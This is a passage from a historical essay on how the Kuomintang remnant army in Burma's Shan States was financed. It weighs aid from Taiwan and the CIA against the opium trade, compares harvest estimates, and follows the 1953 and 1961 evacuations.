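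The Thai police who might have seized the army's opium stood to profit from its safe arrival, and American weapons made those police stronger. This arrangement was worth as much to the army as a subsidy, because its caravans could carry opium to the Thai border but needed a buyer there who could move many tonnes without fear of arrest.

McCoy argues that the CIA encouraged the partnership between Phao and the army to give the troops a secure rear area in Thailand. But the connection went back to 1943, when a Thai army occupying Kengtung made an informal truce with the Nationalist 93rd Division across the Yunnan border, and Thai officers gave their Chinese counterparts whisky, cigarettes and guns. Scott thinks a shared interest in opium lay behind the truce, although he admits that the historian he mainly relies on never mentions opium. Thailand's postwar military rulers came from that Thai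 army. American aid made Phao richer and more powerful, but he might well have bought the opium without it.

The *Saturday Evening Post* exposed Phao's staged seizure of twenty tons of opium, and in 1955–56 the CIA's support for him began to wane. In 1957 a rival general, Sarit Thanarat, overthrew him and, by Scott's account, took over the drug trade. The Kuomintang army kept selling its opium in Thailand afterwards, so it apparently needed a protector in power there more than it needed Phao himself.

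### What the Americans knew about the opium

American officials knew that their Thai partners dealt in opium. The historian William Walker found that reports of the Thai army's involvement had reached the State Department by the autumn of 1949, and that officials put the alliance with the generals ahead of drug control. Helliwell had used opium to buy intelligence in wartime Yunnan, where it served as hard currency, according to a 1980 *Wall Street Journal* article. Given that experience, he very likely understood that Li Mi's soldiers supported themselves with opium.

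There is less evidence that the CIA's own planes carried the drug, though they quite likely did. William Corson, a marine officer who had once worked with the CIA, wrote in 1977 that aircraft under contract to the OPC flew opium from the army's base to Bangkok, and that the pilots often acted as go-betweens with the buyers. He was in a position to hear such things, but he was writing more than twenty years later and thought the whole project foolish. Scott adds that financiers linked to the Kuomintang owned 60 per cent of the company that held CAT's planes, and concludes that Washington could not control what the airline did. This explains how opium could have got on board but does not prove that it did.

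Some people at CIA headquarters seem to have found out and objected. A biographer of Allen Dulles, then Smith's deputy, writes that in 1952 Smith had to send senior officials to Thailand to clear up "a mess of opium trading" under cover of operations against China. Scott also repeats a story, based only on the word of a former CIA officer, that one American intelligence officer murdered another who was investigating the flow of drugs through Thailand.

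Scott emphasises the record of Harry Anslinger, who ran the American Federal Bureau of Narcotics. Anslinger's annual reports listed several seizures of opium from the Thai monopoly in 1949 and 1950, but only one seizure of Thai drugs in the next decade. Meanwhile he blamed Communist China for moving 200 to 400 tons of opium a year from Yunnan to Bangkok. Scott concludes that Anslinger was protecting the CIA's allies. He may have been, but seizures can fall for many reasons, and accusing Peking suited American policy whether or not anyone at the CIA had asked him to.

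Scott's boldest suggestion is that some of the operation's organisers meant to revive the opium trade from the start. He relies mainly on their wartime experience in China and on Helliwell's later work for a Miami bank that allegedly laundered drug money. He presents this as a possibility and acknowledges that the OPC's records are still closed. McCoy's charge is easier to support. He says the CIA allied itself with men it knew to be traffickers, gave them arms and protection, and let the trade continue because it cared more about fighting Communism. The surviving evidence fits that account well, and no one has produced an American order to promote opium sales.

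### Taiwan's supplies to 1961

After the defeat in Yunnan, Taiwan became more directly involved in supporting the army. In December 1951 Li Mi opened a military school at Mong Hsat, with himself as principal and officers from Taiwan among the instructors. According to Liu and Tsou, it trained more than 2,800 men in four courses over the next year and a half, in subjects such as gunnery, signals and supply. The army could not have got this training from the Shan villages or easily bought it with opium money.

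The flights from Taiwan began on 1 April 1952 and ended on 27 August 1953. Thirty planes brought in some passengers and only about forty tonnes of arms, ammunition, explosives, radios and medical stores. That is a little over three kilograms for each of 12,000 soldiers. Two large opium caravans could have carried all of it, but somebody still had to supply it. Because space on the planes was so short, Taiwan chose new and scarce weapons. Liu and Tsou write that the ammunition nearly always arrived when units were in danger of running out.

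| Period | Sponsor | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1950 | Taiwan | 50,000 baht | Qin |
| From May 1950 | Taiwan | 100,000 baht a month | Qin |
| From July 1950 | Taiwan | 200,000 baht a month | Qin |
| September 1951 to April 1952 | United States | $75,000 a month | Liu and Tsou |
| April 1952 to August 1953 | Taiwan | 30 flights carrying about 40 tonnes | Liu and Tsou |

During the first evacuation, Taiwan announced that it had cut ties with the troops who stayed in Burma, and it did stop supplying them for a time. But it secretly sent General Liu Yuan-lin to command them and renamed them the Yunnan People's Anti-Communist Volunteer Army, which was still to obey Taipei's orders.

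Deliveries resumed at some point. When Burmese troops captured the army's headquarters early in 1961, they found American ammunition. In February the Burmese shot down an aircraft bringing the army supplies. Captured arms could have been left over from Operation Paper, but the flight showed that Taiwan was still helping the army that winter. The American government established that some of the weapons it had given Taiwan to defend itself had ended up in Burma, and it insisted that Taiwan bring the troops home. Neither Liu and Tsou nor Scott gives a figure for what Taiwan sent between 1954 and 1961, so it is impossible to tell how far these supplies met the army's needs.

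Even the break of 1961 may not have been complete. Liu and Tsou write that Tuan had agreed to leave for Taiwan when an officer from its intelligence bureau secretly brought him orders to stay. A former head of the bureau denied that Tuan's and Li's armies were connected with the bureau's own armed units. If Tuan did receive those orders, he stayed in the hills partly because Taipei wanted him there, although the same article says he asked for supplies for years afterwards and got none.

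### Whether aid paid only for growth

Those who favour the opium explanation can reply, with good reason, that aid made the army bigger while opium kept it alive. The army grew from about 2,000 men to 12,000 in the years when foreign arms were arriving, and the cash that came with them could not have supported so many. The American subsidy of $75,000 a month would have come to $900,000 over a full year, while a single 20-tonne load of opium bought from farmers could bring in $1.22 million at 1955 prices, before transport costs. Even Scott, who blames the United States for most of what happened, calls the troops "self-supporting, off-the-books allies" and thinks this was part of their appeal to the CIA.

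But aid also kept the army alive at some critical moments. In May 1950, by Ho's estimate, the force was a few weeks from collapse, and Taiwan sent the money it needed. In 1952 and 1953, Taiwan's planes brought ammunition to units that were about to run out. Opium would have been a poor substitute for this aid at either time. The army did not yet have its network of villages and caravans in the spring of 1950, and it could not buy ammunition in Thailand that summer even with dollars. When the opium business became large, it needed a buyer like Phao.

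The sponsors had less control over the army than their importance to it would suggest. On 3 August 1950, according to Qin, Taipei ordered the troops to leave Burma for Yunnan by the 14th, but they went to Mong Hsat instead. Two years later, Taipei told Li Mi to break off relations with the Karen rebels. Liu and Tsou write that he kept up the alliance because the army's survival depended on it, and that he asked Chiang to let his men remain in southern Burma and receive supplies by sea. Chiang agreed. Li Mi could bargain like this partly because his men already got their food, and much of their money, from the Shan States.

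## How much opium there was and who caused the boom

Nobody knows how much opium the Shan States produced when the remnant army arrived. Some writers, citing the journalist Bertil Lintner, say Burma's harvest rose from 30 tons at independence in 1948 to 600 tons in the mid-1950s. Buchanan, who collected estimates from colonial, United Nations and American documents, gives only 150 tons for 1955.

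The size of the existing opium trade matters because an army could take a share of a large trade. If the trade was small, the army had to make farmers grow more opium before it could live on the proceeds, and that took time, soldiers and weapons.

### The estimates

The table compares Buchanan's figures with Lintner's and with an American customs estimate quoted in *Cooking the Books* (2013), Jonathan Marshall's study of Cold War drug propaganda.

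| Year | Tons | Measure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 37 | Harvest, Burma | League of Nations |
| 1936 | 8 | Harvest, Burma | League of Nations |
| 1939 | 12.7 | Harvest, Burma | British government |
| 1948 | 30 | Harvest, Burma | Lintner |
| 1955 | 150 | Harvest, Burma | CIA, according to Buchanan |
| Mid-1950s | 500 | Exports from Burma, Laos and Yunnan | U.S. Customs |
| Mid-1950s | 600 | Harvest, Burma | Lintner |
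| 1958 | 18 | Harvest, Burma | Chao Tzang Yawnghwe, a Shan exile |
| 1964 | 300–400 | Harvest, Burma | United Nations team in Burma |
| 1967 | 705–775 | Harvest, Burma | United Nations team in Thailand |
| 1968 | 400 | Harvest, Burma | U.S. Bureau of Narcotics |

Buchanan uses his figures for Burma's opium harvest only to show a general upward trend, because the methods behind them differ and many of the people who made the estimates never explained how. Treated as a series, the figures would show changes that nobody has suggested took place: a fall of almost nine-tenths between 1955 and 1958, about a twentyfold rise by 1964, and then a drop of 300 tons or more in a single year after 1967.

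The pre-war figures are probably too low. Under a law of 1923, officials west of the Salween registered growers and tried to buy the whole crop, so the reported harvest included only the opium they knew about. Collins (2017), in *Empire, war, decolonisation and the birth of the illicit opium trade*, writes that the British did not apply the law east of the river, where their control was weak and farmers had no other cash crop. But the east was the main opium-growing area. In 1937 a British commissioner, quoted in the Transnational Institute's *Drugs and Conflict in Burma (Myanmar)* (2003), wrote that opium was the only product of Kokang and the Wa States valuable enough to pay for its own transport to market. The figure of 12.7 tons for 1939 is one that British officials proposed to send to the League of Nations. They had a reason to prefer a low figure, because they had spent much of the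 decade protecting the Shan States from international limits on opium.

Buchanan took the 150 tons for 1955 from a 1956 CIA report, where it is the amount that Burma, Laos and Thailand together could export after supplying their own smokers. Unless the CIA also put Burma's harvest at 150 tons, Buchanan used the wrong figure. Ralph Kelly, the head of U.S. Customs, put exports at about 500 tons in the same period. His figure included Yunnan and left out Thailand, but this can hardly explain the gap, since the CIA thought very little opium still came out of Yunnan.

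Writers also lose track of what figures refer to as they copy them. Buchanan's table lists Laos's production as 60 tons in 1944, while McCoy gives 60 tons for all of French Indochina at the end of the war and 30 for Laos.

Politics distorted some of the numbers too. In 1952 Harry Anslinger told the United Nations that Communist China was producing more than 4,000 tons of opium a year. According to Marshall, Anslinger had no full-time agents in the Far East at the time, and he or an aide had cut the other main Asian suppliers out of his report. Kelly was also arguing a case when he gave his 500-ton figure, in a letter disputing Anslinger's claims about China, but he had better information, from customs offices in Hong Kong and Japan.

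Weather alone could make two accurate estimates disagree. Khun Sa, who became the region's best-known trafficker, told American officials in the late 1970s that Shan State produced 400 to 450 tons in a good year and 200 to 250 in a bad one. Even in 2003, a United Nations survey that combined satellite pictures with visits to about 13 per cent of the villages in Shan State could only place Burma's harvest between 560 and 1,060 tons, according to the Transnational Institute. Many poppy fields were too small to tell apart from bean fields in the pictures. Investigators in the 1950s had no satellites and could not travel freely in the hills.

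The most trustworthy early figure is probably the 1964 estimate of 300 to 400 tons, because the team that made it was studying Burma's own opium districts. The much higher estimate for 1967 comes from a survey of Thailand. Lintner's 600 tons is likely too high for Burma alone, since it would mean that the harvest shrank by a third or more in the decade before 1964. His 30 tons for 1948 is more plausible. McCoy estimates that the whole region produced less than 80 tons after the war, including 30 in Laos, which leaves under 50 for Burma and Thailand, but he relied on the same colonial figures that missed so much of the crop. Burma probably produced some tens of tons at independence, perhaps more, and a few hundred by the early 1960s.

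### Whether the army forced the increase

The army cannot have created the trade, because it was dealing in opium within months of its arrival. As Marshall points out, the *New York Times* reported in May 1950 that the troops were "engaging extensively in opium dealing". Farmers in Burma sow poppies mainly in September and October and harvest them in February and March, so the local crop of 1950 was planted before the soldiers came. The soldiers were either selling opium they had carried from Yunnan, where they had also profited from the drug, or buying or taking what other people had planted.

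The Second World War had loosened the old controls on opium. When British officials withdrew from the Kachin hills, north of the Shan States, they told the inhabitants that the ban on growing poppies no longer applied. Collins explains that the military administration that returned with the Allied armies could even let poppy growing spread into districts where it had been illegal. British and American troops routinely paid local guides in opium, according to Cultural Survival. After independence, companies licensed by the Burmese government went on buying opium west of the Salween and selling it within Shan State until the mid-1960s.

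But the army probably did enlarge the harvest in the 1950s. Buchanan dates the rise in Kokang, the Wa States and the border districts east of the Salween to the early and mid-1950s, when the army was collecting its opium tax there. Events in Indochina show that such a tax could increase production quickly. In 1940 the French colonial government raised the tax in Nong Het, a district of northern Laos, from three silver piastres to eight, and let people pay it in opium. According to Buchanan, opium production in Laos rose as a result from about 15 tons to about 40. Force was only part of the cause, because French officials also handed out seed and, according to McCoy, offered farmers very high prices, whereas the remnant army relied much more on threats.

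Coercion by the army is a poor explanation for the spread of opium growing west of the Salween. Apart from a few old opium districts such as Loi Maw, farmers there did not take up the crop on a large scale until after 1963. By then the army had its headquarters in Thailand and no longer governed villages that it could tax, although its caravans still worked west of the river and a reliable buyer may have encouraged farmers to plant. Other armed groups also found it hard to impose a new crop. Shan rebels told Adrian Cowell that they had trouble persuading farmers to switch to opium in places where nobody had traditionally grown it.

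### The loss of Chinese and Iranian opium

One explanation for the boom is that prohibition elsewhere cut South-East Asia's opium supply. Before the war, the region's governments had sold smokers imported opium, much of it from China and Iran. Both countries then suppressed the crop. Buchanan dates both prohibitions to the early 1950s, although other histories date Iran's law to 1955. Smokers still wanted about as much opium as before, so other producers had to supply it.

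The CIA favoured this explanation. In an October 1970 survey of the world opium trade, it called the closing of China's illicit market the most important upheaval since the war, and thought that Burma, Laos and Thailand had probably grown more opium to compensate. The agency inferred this from a fall in seizures of Chinese opium and had no reliable series of harvest figures to test it against.

China's prohibition seems to have cut the supply drastically, though not all at once. Officials in Baoshan, a county in western Yunnan, ran campaigns against opium in 1952, 1954, 1964 and 1965, so the first can't have succeeded completely. In 1956 the CIA thought that hill peoples in Yunnan were still selling opium across the border, but for no more than $500,000 a year. At the 1955 prices Buchanan gives, that would have bought about 33 tons from growers in the hills or 8 tons at the Thai border.

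Prohibition in China also drove opium growers into Burma. Communist reforms were hard on landowners, Christians, Kuomintang supporters and opium producers, and many of them left. Some settled in the Wa and Kokang districts on hillsides with soil too poor for rice, and grew opium to trade for food. This helps explain why the increase began along the Chinese border, where the army also happened to be.

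Buchanan nevertheless thinks the market explains too little. Farmers west of the Salween could have met the same demand ten years earlier than they did. Kachin State had suitable land but produced much less. Nepal and Bulgaria have the right climate for poppies but never became large illicit producers. Higher prices did not always increase production either. Families worked their own plots without hired labour, and Cowell found that among some hill peoples production often fell when prices rose.

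These are good objections, but Buchanan goes too far when he also treats Laos as evidence against the market explanation. He points out that the boom there began in the early 1940s, a decade before the one in Burma. But the war had cut the French off from foreign opium, and they imposed their opium tax to get farmers to make up the shortage. Something similar probably happened in Burma ten years later. The army could sell the opium it collected as tax because it had buyers in Thailand, who needed Burmese opium partly because the old suppliers had gone.

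### War and hunger

Buchanan's own explanation starts with food. Hill farmers lived close to hunger and avoided risks, and rain or strong wind could ruin an opium crop. In peacetime, people in the valleys west of the Salween had good rice land and little reason to plant anything else. Then soldiers began taking their rice and animals and forcing men to carry army supplies when they were needed in the fields. Many families moved to remote hillsides, where they were safer but could not grow enough to eat.

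Opium suited people in that position. It was ready to sell about four months after planting. A family could bury it, store it for years or carry a large part of its wealth away in a small bundle. Buyers collected it from the village, so the farmer did not have to take it to market past several groups of armed men.

This accounts for the growth west of the Salween better than the other two explanations. The Burmese army expanded its operations against Shan rebels there in the 1960s, and opium growing spread at about the same time. Cowell reported that soldiers took 500 to 2,000 kyats a month from people who wanted to escape porter duty, and as much as 30 per cent of the rice crop. Cowell, who had travelled with Shan rebels, guessed that such treatment had doubled or trebled the opium harvest. The map Buchanan uses to show the change after 1963 also rests partly on reports from the headquarters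 of the Shan State Army, which was fighting the Burmese government and had a motive to blame it.

The figures for Kachin State do not support Buchanan's argument, although he suggests they do. A revolt began there in 1961, and he describes the same flight from the valleys to the hills. The estimated harvest was 69 tons in 1962–63, 50 tons in 1971 and over 200 tons in 1974. These estimates may be bad, but if they are even roughly right, the harvest did not increase during the first ten years of war and then more than quadrupled in three years.

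East of the Salween, hunger and coercion are hard to separate as causes of poppy growing, because the remnant army was one of the forces taking people's food. A village that had lost its rice to the soldiers and also owed them a tax in opium had two reasons to plant poppies. The army probably drove up the harvest in these eastern districts during the 1950s. The later and wider growth probably owed more to the war between the Burmese government and its other opponents. In both periods, the extra opium could be sold because supply from China had ended.

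### How large a harvest the army needed

The army could have replaced its American subsidy with a fairly small amount of opium. At 1955 prices, buying about 15 tons a year from farmers and selling it in Chiang Mai would have earned as much as the subsidy, before transport and other costs. That is a tenth of Buchanan's estimate of the 1955 harvest and a fortieth of Lintner's estimate for the same period. The subsidy never covered all the army's needs, so 15 tons is a minimum, but on either estimate there was plenty of opium available.

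The first years are more doubtful. Fifteen tons was half of Lintner's estimate of the 1948 harvest and more than the whole reported harvest of 1939. If those figures are right, the army could not have lived on the existing trade, especially since local rulers and merchants already claimed shares of the crop. It first had to make farmers grow more, which it did with soldiers whom Taiwan and the United States were arming. Low estimates therefore strengthen the case that foreign governments supported the army until opium could. But if Kokang and the Wa States were already growing far more than the British counted, the army could have taken over a large existing trade within a season or two and would have needed its sponsors' money much less.

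By the late 1960s, even a bad harvest produced enough opium for the Third and Fifth Armies. A quarter of a 200-ton crop would have earned them nearly $1.8 million at 1974 prices after they paid the farmers. A quarter of the crop estimated for 1967 would have been more than three times as much opium, although a crop that size would probably have pushed the price down. In either case, the generals still had to get the opium to a buyer.

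## What the army did when outside pay stopped

The army went without its usual sponsors three times: in 1950, before American weapons arrived; in 1953–54, when Taiwan publicly disowned the troops who stayed in Burma; and after 1961, when Taiwan cut off most of those who were left. If opium had replaced the support of the state it had lost, the army should have stayed much the same through these periods, but if it depended on foreign governments, it should have shrunk, broken up or looked for a new sponsor.

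### The first year in Burma

In 1950 the army had plenty of guns but was short of ammunition, food and cash. The CIA reported in November that its 2,700 men had about 3,300 rifles, carbines and machine guns, most of them American-made. The men grew some vegetables to add to the food they bought with the Bangkok embassy's small payments.

Opium already brought in some income, but the officers could not rely on it. The regent of Kengtung was their partner in the trade as well as their lender, so when they quarrelled with his staff, they lost both his loans and his partnership. Later, the army taxed villages and ran its own caravans, so it no longer depended on any one local ruler.

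According to Strong, Li Mi's officers made a lot of trouble at the Bangkok embassy, demanding money, supplies and diplomatic support. Ho Shu-chuan's warning in May suggests real hardship, which Taiwan's monthly grant relieved. The officers' demands are weaker evidence of hardship, since Li Kuo-hui wanted his five million baht partly to bring in more guerrillas from Yunnan.

This is good evidence that the army needed a government behind it, but only for its first months, before it controlled the villages that later fed it. Taiwan's diplomats then still described it as an army on its way home. According to the U.S. State Department, the chargé in Bangkok told the American ambassador in July that the troops meant to keep their weapons and fight as guerrillas in Yunnan. In August Yeh said that a small party had already gone back to look for a safe place to cross, but he would not guarantee that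 the rest would follow, even if somebody gave them ammunition.

### The complaint to the United Nations

On 1 March 1953 the army ordered that any village claiming to have no food must hand over men instead. The CIA's *Chinese Nationalist Forces in Burma* (19 August 1953) reports that many Lahu around Mong Pu-awn volunteered. It also reports that the people of Nawng Fuk asked the Burmese for weapons and killed two Chinese soldiers in an ambush, and that the army burned their village.

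Apart from opium and government support, the army could also draw on donations from Chinese communities in Southeast Asia. The CIA's *Chinese Nationalist Forces in Burma* (April 1953) passed on a claim by the Nationalists at Mong Hsat that Chinese community leaders in Burma, Thailand and Malaya had promised to support any attempt to re-enter Yunnan. Contributions and recruits were reaching the town, and morale had improved. Donors would give only while they believed the army meant to fight its way back into China, so its generals had a financial reason to keep talking about the cause, whether or not they still believed in it. The men at Mong Hsat already feared another Burmese attack more than they feared the Communists across the border.

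Burma had been threatening to go to the United Nations since July 1950. By Cui's account, it turned to diplomacy only after it sent its best troops against the Kuomintang army in 1953 and lost. It filed its complaint of aggression in late March. In April the General Assembly condemned the presence of the Kuomintang troops, and Burma, Thailand, the United States and Taiwan began talks in Bangkok about removing them.

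Taiwan's government was divided over whether to keep the troops in Burma. The State Department's *Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China* (1953), a message sent in May, explained that the foreign ministry wanted them out. Other groups, including a largely autonomous Continental Operations Department, wanted to keep them there and go on supplying them. American officials had heard of a plan to stir up a Shan revolt and set up an independent state under Chinese control. They had also heard that an airline called Fu Shing was trying to buy four-engined aircraft, presumably for supply flights.

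The State Department thought each of these reports doubtful but took them seriously as a group. It wanted Taiwan's foreign minister to understand that new airdrops would defy the United Nations and might help Peking win China's seat there. The American embassy delivered the warning on 10 June. According to Liu and Tsou's dates, the supply flights continued for another eleven weeks.

Neither the army nor its friends in Taipei intended it to leave. In August the CIA reported that the army apparently had no plans to carry out whatever the four governments decided. More and more local people were joining, and many of the soldiers now thought of Burma as their homeland.

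### The first evacuation

The first soldiers came out of the jungle in early November 1953. *Evacuation of Guerrillas* (1953), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, identifies their leader as General Li Kuo-hui, who had brought the troops out of Yunnan almost four years before. TIME counted 148 officers and men and two young wives. Most were fit, but some had malaria, tuberculosis or hookworm. A supervisory team from the four governments met them in a clearing, and the evacuees flew to Taiwan after medical examinations.

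Taiwan had agreed to take only about 2,000 men from an army that Burma estimated at 12,000. It promised to disown anyone who stayed, and Burma planned to treat those men as bandits. The Taipei Times' *March 18 to March 24* (2019) recounts that Taiwan told other governments it had no control over the soldiers who refused to come back. Yeh had prepared much the same answer in 1950.

On 5 November a committee of the General Assembly put off its debate on Burma's complaint to see how the evacuation would go. By the time the debate resumed on 27 November, the first group had left. It included several young boys, some of them apparently soldiers' sons. Burma objected that local recruits were leaving in place of Chinese soldiers. *Evacuation of Chinese Nationalists from Burma* (1953), a CIA briefing of 1 December, noted that the men had handed in very few weapons, mostly junk, and that more than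 230 of the evacuees were women and children. William Donovan, the American ambassador to Thailand, had gone into the jungle to see the first group off, but now considered the evacuation a farce. On 8 December, according to the United Nations, the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 56 votes to none, with Taiwan, which then held China's seat, abstaining.

The local recruits among the evacuees are weaker evidence than Burma thought, because many of the army's soldiers came from the Shan hills by 1953, and a Lahu or Shan evacuee could well have been a real member. The junk weapons suggest that the troops who stayed meant to go on fighting. They do not show that Taiwan was going to supply those troops, since men who expected no more deliveries would also have had reason to keep their good rifles.

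The CIA had other reasons to think that Taiwan never meant to break up the whole force. The American air attaché had seen a new airstrip under construction in territory held by the Nationalists and Karen rebels. The latest evacuees were also handing out leaflets asking people to cooperate with a supposedly local anti-Communist army that was staying behind.

Taiwan's supply flights to the troops had probably stopped by the winter of 1953–54. The CIA's *Li Mi's Forces in Burma* (1954) found no evidence, as of 25 January, that Taiwan was sending them anything. Secret flights could have escaped notice, but American officials had been watching for them since the previous spring, and Liu and Tsou date the last flight to August.

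Taiwan still commanded the troops after the payments stopped. According to the same CIA report, Liu Yuan-lin was in charge while Li Mi was in Taiwan, and he agreed to send out another 1,000 men. A spokesman for the army told the joint committee in Bangkok that 2,000 to 3,000 soldiers and dependants would leave if Burma accepted certain conditions.

### The men who stayed in 1954

The army lost Mong Hsat within months. The CIA's *Chinese Nationalist and Burmese Forces in the Kengtung Area* (18 June 1954) reports that the Chinese buildings at the airfield had burned in March and that the soldiers had moved into the jungle, where they hoped to be safe from bombing until the rains. It adds that several thousand of their wives and children had fled to Thailand, and that Burmese troops had twice crossed the border after them. A year earlier, the army had beaten the best troops Burma could send.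 The end of Taiwan's deliveries may explain the change, but thousands of soldiers had also left for Taiwan by then.

The evacuation removed 6,568 soldiers by Cui's count, or between 6,600 and 7,200 people according to the Taipei Times. About 5,000 stayed. Lahu refugees also gave the CIA a figure of 5,000, but they were describing only the jungles around Mong Hsat, and other Nationalist units were still moving into the area. Suh Ping Ling, a Yunnanese leader who had gone to Taiwan in November 1953, was back by February, commanding 2,000 troops further north near the Chinese border. If the refugees had not counted his men, as many as 7,000 soldiers may have remained.

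A Chinese officer told a Lahu chief that these troops planned to seize the Salween ferry when the rains came, cut off Burmese reinforcements and surround the 500 or so soldiers at Mong Hsat. Suh Ping Ling's brother planned instead to take 1,000 of his men across the border and join the Communists.

At least 5,000 soldiers stayed in the field after their supplies stopped and they lost the rice land around their headquarters. They could still tax villages in food and opium, so the fact that they stayed is some of the best evidence that local income could keep a large force together. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how long they had to rely on that income, but the date when Taiwan resumed its deliveries is unknown.

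### The attack of 1960–61

By 1960 the army had recovered. It had five divisions, which it called armies, each responsible for a separate area. Li Wen-huan already commanded the Third Army and Tuan Shi-wen the Fifth, both under Liu Yuan-lin. That year Taiwan also sent in a special force of 1,000 men it had trained.

Chinese troops crossed the border in mid-November to attack the army jointly with the Burmese. Cui writes that their first operation lasted two months and was disappointing. The Nationalists lost two division commanders and 740 soldiers in the second, which began on 25 January 1961. Cui puts the Chinese force at 10,000 troops, whereas McCoy puts it at 20,000, along with 5,000 Burmese. McCoy writes that most of the 10,000 troops defending the headquarters at Mong Pa Liao, in Kengtung, escaped across the Mekong into Laos.

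*Dragon in the golden triangle* (2023), a study based mainly on Chinese sources, holds that this campaign finally ended the dispute over the Nationalist troops. The army permanently lost its main bases in Burma, but if McCoy's figure is right, the loss of 740 men left more than nine-tenths of the soldiers free to keep fighting or trading elsewhere.

The second evacuation began in mid-March and ended on 12 April. Trucks and ferries took the evacuees from north-west Laos to Chiang Rai in Thailand, where they boarded planes for Taiwan. Cui, citing a CIA report, counts 3,371 soldiers and 825 dependants, or 4,196 people. McCoy's figure of about 4,200 evidently refers to the same group, although he calls them all regular soldiers. Taiwan then said it was not responsible for the "few" who remained.

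About as many soldiers stayed behind as left. On 1 April the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1961) put the number remaining at 3,000 to 4,000. Tuan had 1,500 to 2,000 men in Thailand, more than 1,500 others in Laos had refused to go, and several hundred were scattered about Burma. Roughly 340 more people flew out before the airlift ended, which would leave 2,700 to 3,700.

| Date | Left for Taiwan | Stayed behind | Source |
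|---|---|---|---|
| November 1953 to June 1954 | 6,568 soldiers | about 5,000 | Cui |
| November 1953 to June 1954 | 6,600–7,200 people | not given | Taipei Times |
| June 1954 | not given | about 5,000 near Mong Hsat | CIA |
| To 1 April 1961 | 3,852 people | 3,000–4,000 | CIA |
| To 12 April 1961 | 3,371 soldiers, 825 dependants | not given | Cui |
| To 12 April 1961 | about 4,200 | 2,000–3,000 in Laos | McCoy |
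| After 1961 | none | 3,600 in three commands | McCoy |

McCoy's figures are hard to reconcile. If 10,000 men defended Mong Pa Liao, subtracting the 740 losses and the roughly 4,200 men evacuated leaves a little over 5,000, but the three later commands he describes had only 3,600 men in total. Nearly 1,500 men may have left, but more likely the figure of 10,000 was too high or included civilians.

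McCoy and the CIA also disagree about where the troops were. McCoy writes that they stayed in Laos until mid-1962, serving as a special battalion that the CIA had hired for the right-wing general Phoumi Nosavan, and set up their bases in Thailand only after that. But the CIA placed Tuan's men in Thailand as early as April 1961. The battalion may have consisted mostly of soldiers other than Tuan's, perhaps including Li Wen-huan's. If so, part of the army found a new employer within a year, as the foreign-support explanation would predict.

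### Why they refused to leave

Most of the men who stayed came from Yunnan and knew nobody in Taiwan. According to Cui, their officers also expected to lose their standing there, because most had come up through irregular units that Taipei did not trust. Many of Tuan's soldiers had married and settled in Burma, and they had villages in Thailand where they could wait out Burmese attacks. The World of Chinese's *The Left Behind Village* adds that the opium trade was making life in the hills increasingly profitable.

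Taiwan planned to send Lai Ming-tang, a deputy chief of its general staff, to make a final appeal in early April. General Dawee, the Thai representative on the evacuation mission, was to go with him and disarm Tuan's men by force if necessary. But Tuan kept his men and their weapons.

McCoy writes that Taiwan recalled its senior commander in 1961 and then cut back its support, "for reasons never fully explained". According to Cui, Taiwan cancelled the Third and Fifth Armies' official status and stopped their supplies because they refused to leave. The CIA's dates fit Cui's account better, because Tuan was already refusing to leave while Taiwan was still trying to persuade him.

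Tuan and Li seem to have lost their pay because they would not leave. They could have expected this, since Taiwan had publicly promised in 1953 to disown the men who stayed. Their refusal suggests that they thought they could support themselves, and opium was the obvious way to do it. But Taiwan had gone on helping the disowned troops after 1954, and the generals may have expected it to do so again. If Tuan received secret orders to stay, as Liu and Tsou claim, he had good reason to expect more help.

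### Three commands

The troops who stayed were split among three commands. Tuan's and Li's armies had lost their pay and lived on income from opium. Ma Ching-kuo's First Independent Unit kept its pay and answered to Chiang Kai-shek's son, Chiang Ching-kuo. Ma's men spied and repeatedly crossed into China to carry out sabotage.

Comparing the units gives only limited evidence that a soldier's work depended on who paid him, because Taiwan chose which unit to keep paying. It picked a small intelligence force that already did the work Taiwan wanted, obeyed its orders and cost far less than the other two armies. The units also helped each other, and Tuan's soldiers joined Ma's men in at least one full-scale raid into China.

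Tuan's force before and after 1961 makes a fairer comparison. In April 1961 it had 1,500 to 2,000 men, and the CIA described it as relatively independent of Taiwan. McCoy gives a later figure of 1,800. Tuan apparently lost very few soldiers when Taiwan's money stopped, although he became more dependent on the opium trade, which his men already knew well. This is stronger evidence for the opium explanation than the evidence from Ma's unit. It does not show that opium would have been enough elsewhere, since Tuan also had a safe place to live in Thailand.

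The CIA thought that without new supplies or direction from Taiwan, these men would probably be incapable of "more than banditry". That was nearly right about their war against China but badly wrong about their prospects, because within a few years the two armies dominated Burma's opium exports.

### Whether Tuan was still fighting

These events suggest a third view of what opium did for the army: it preserved the organisation but not its purpose or unity. Tuan would have rejected this. He called himself the "watchdog at the northern gate" and liked to tell visitors about his battles against Mao in the 1930s, against the Japanese and, more recently, in Yunnan.

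In 1966 he told the *New York Times* that his men had not gone to Taiwan because they had relatives in Yunnan, just across the Burmese border, whereas many miles of water separated Taiwan from the mainland. "Someday we hope to be able to return when the Communists are beaten," he said in the interview, which Cui quotes. An army hoping to fight in China was better placed in the Thai hills than in Taiwan, but he did not claim that his own army would beat the Communists.

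Tuan's men still fought Communists occasionally. They helped Ma's unit with its operations and made some raids of their own, and from the end of 1969 the Thai government recruited them against its own Communist rebels. McCoy's view that Tuan raided China mainly to improve his image may be too harsh, since he would not have needed a joint operation with Ma for that. Still, his 1,800 soldiers made only a few raids in a decade, and many of them spent their working lives guarding and buying opium.

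Opium was probably not the only cause of this. In April 1953, when Taiwan was still flying in weapons, the men at Mong Hsat were already more worried about Burma than about China, and by that August many considered Burma their home. The failed invasions of Yunnan must have discouraged them too. Each evacuation then gave the soldiers who most wanted to serve Taiwan a chance to leave. The commander of the first group in 1953 told TIME that the men coming out over the next few weeks were the core of the army, who still felt bound to obey Taiwan. He had an interest in saying so, and the boys and junk weapons that came out hardly support his claim. The claim is more convincing for 1961, when the CIA judged that Taiwan had taken out most of the men who obeyed it, probably including its special force. The CIA thought most of the rest had never obeyed Taiwan.

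The army was also divided before its pay stopped. Tuan and Li were already running separate armies in separate areas. Their common commander had been Liu Yuan-lin, but after 1961 they had none. Ma, who was on good terms with both, tried to mediate on Taiwan's behalf, but he had little to offer two generals who were earning their own money. McCoy writes that the rift was eventually healed by a battle at Ban Khwan, Laos, which the generals fought in 1967 over a rival's opium caravan.

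## What the army needed from Thailand and Laos

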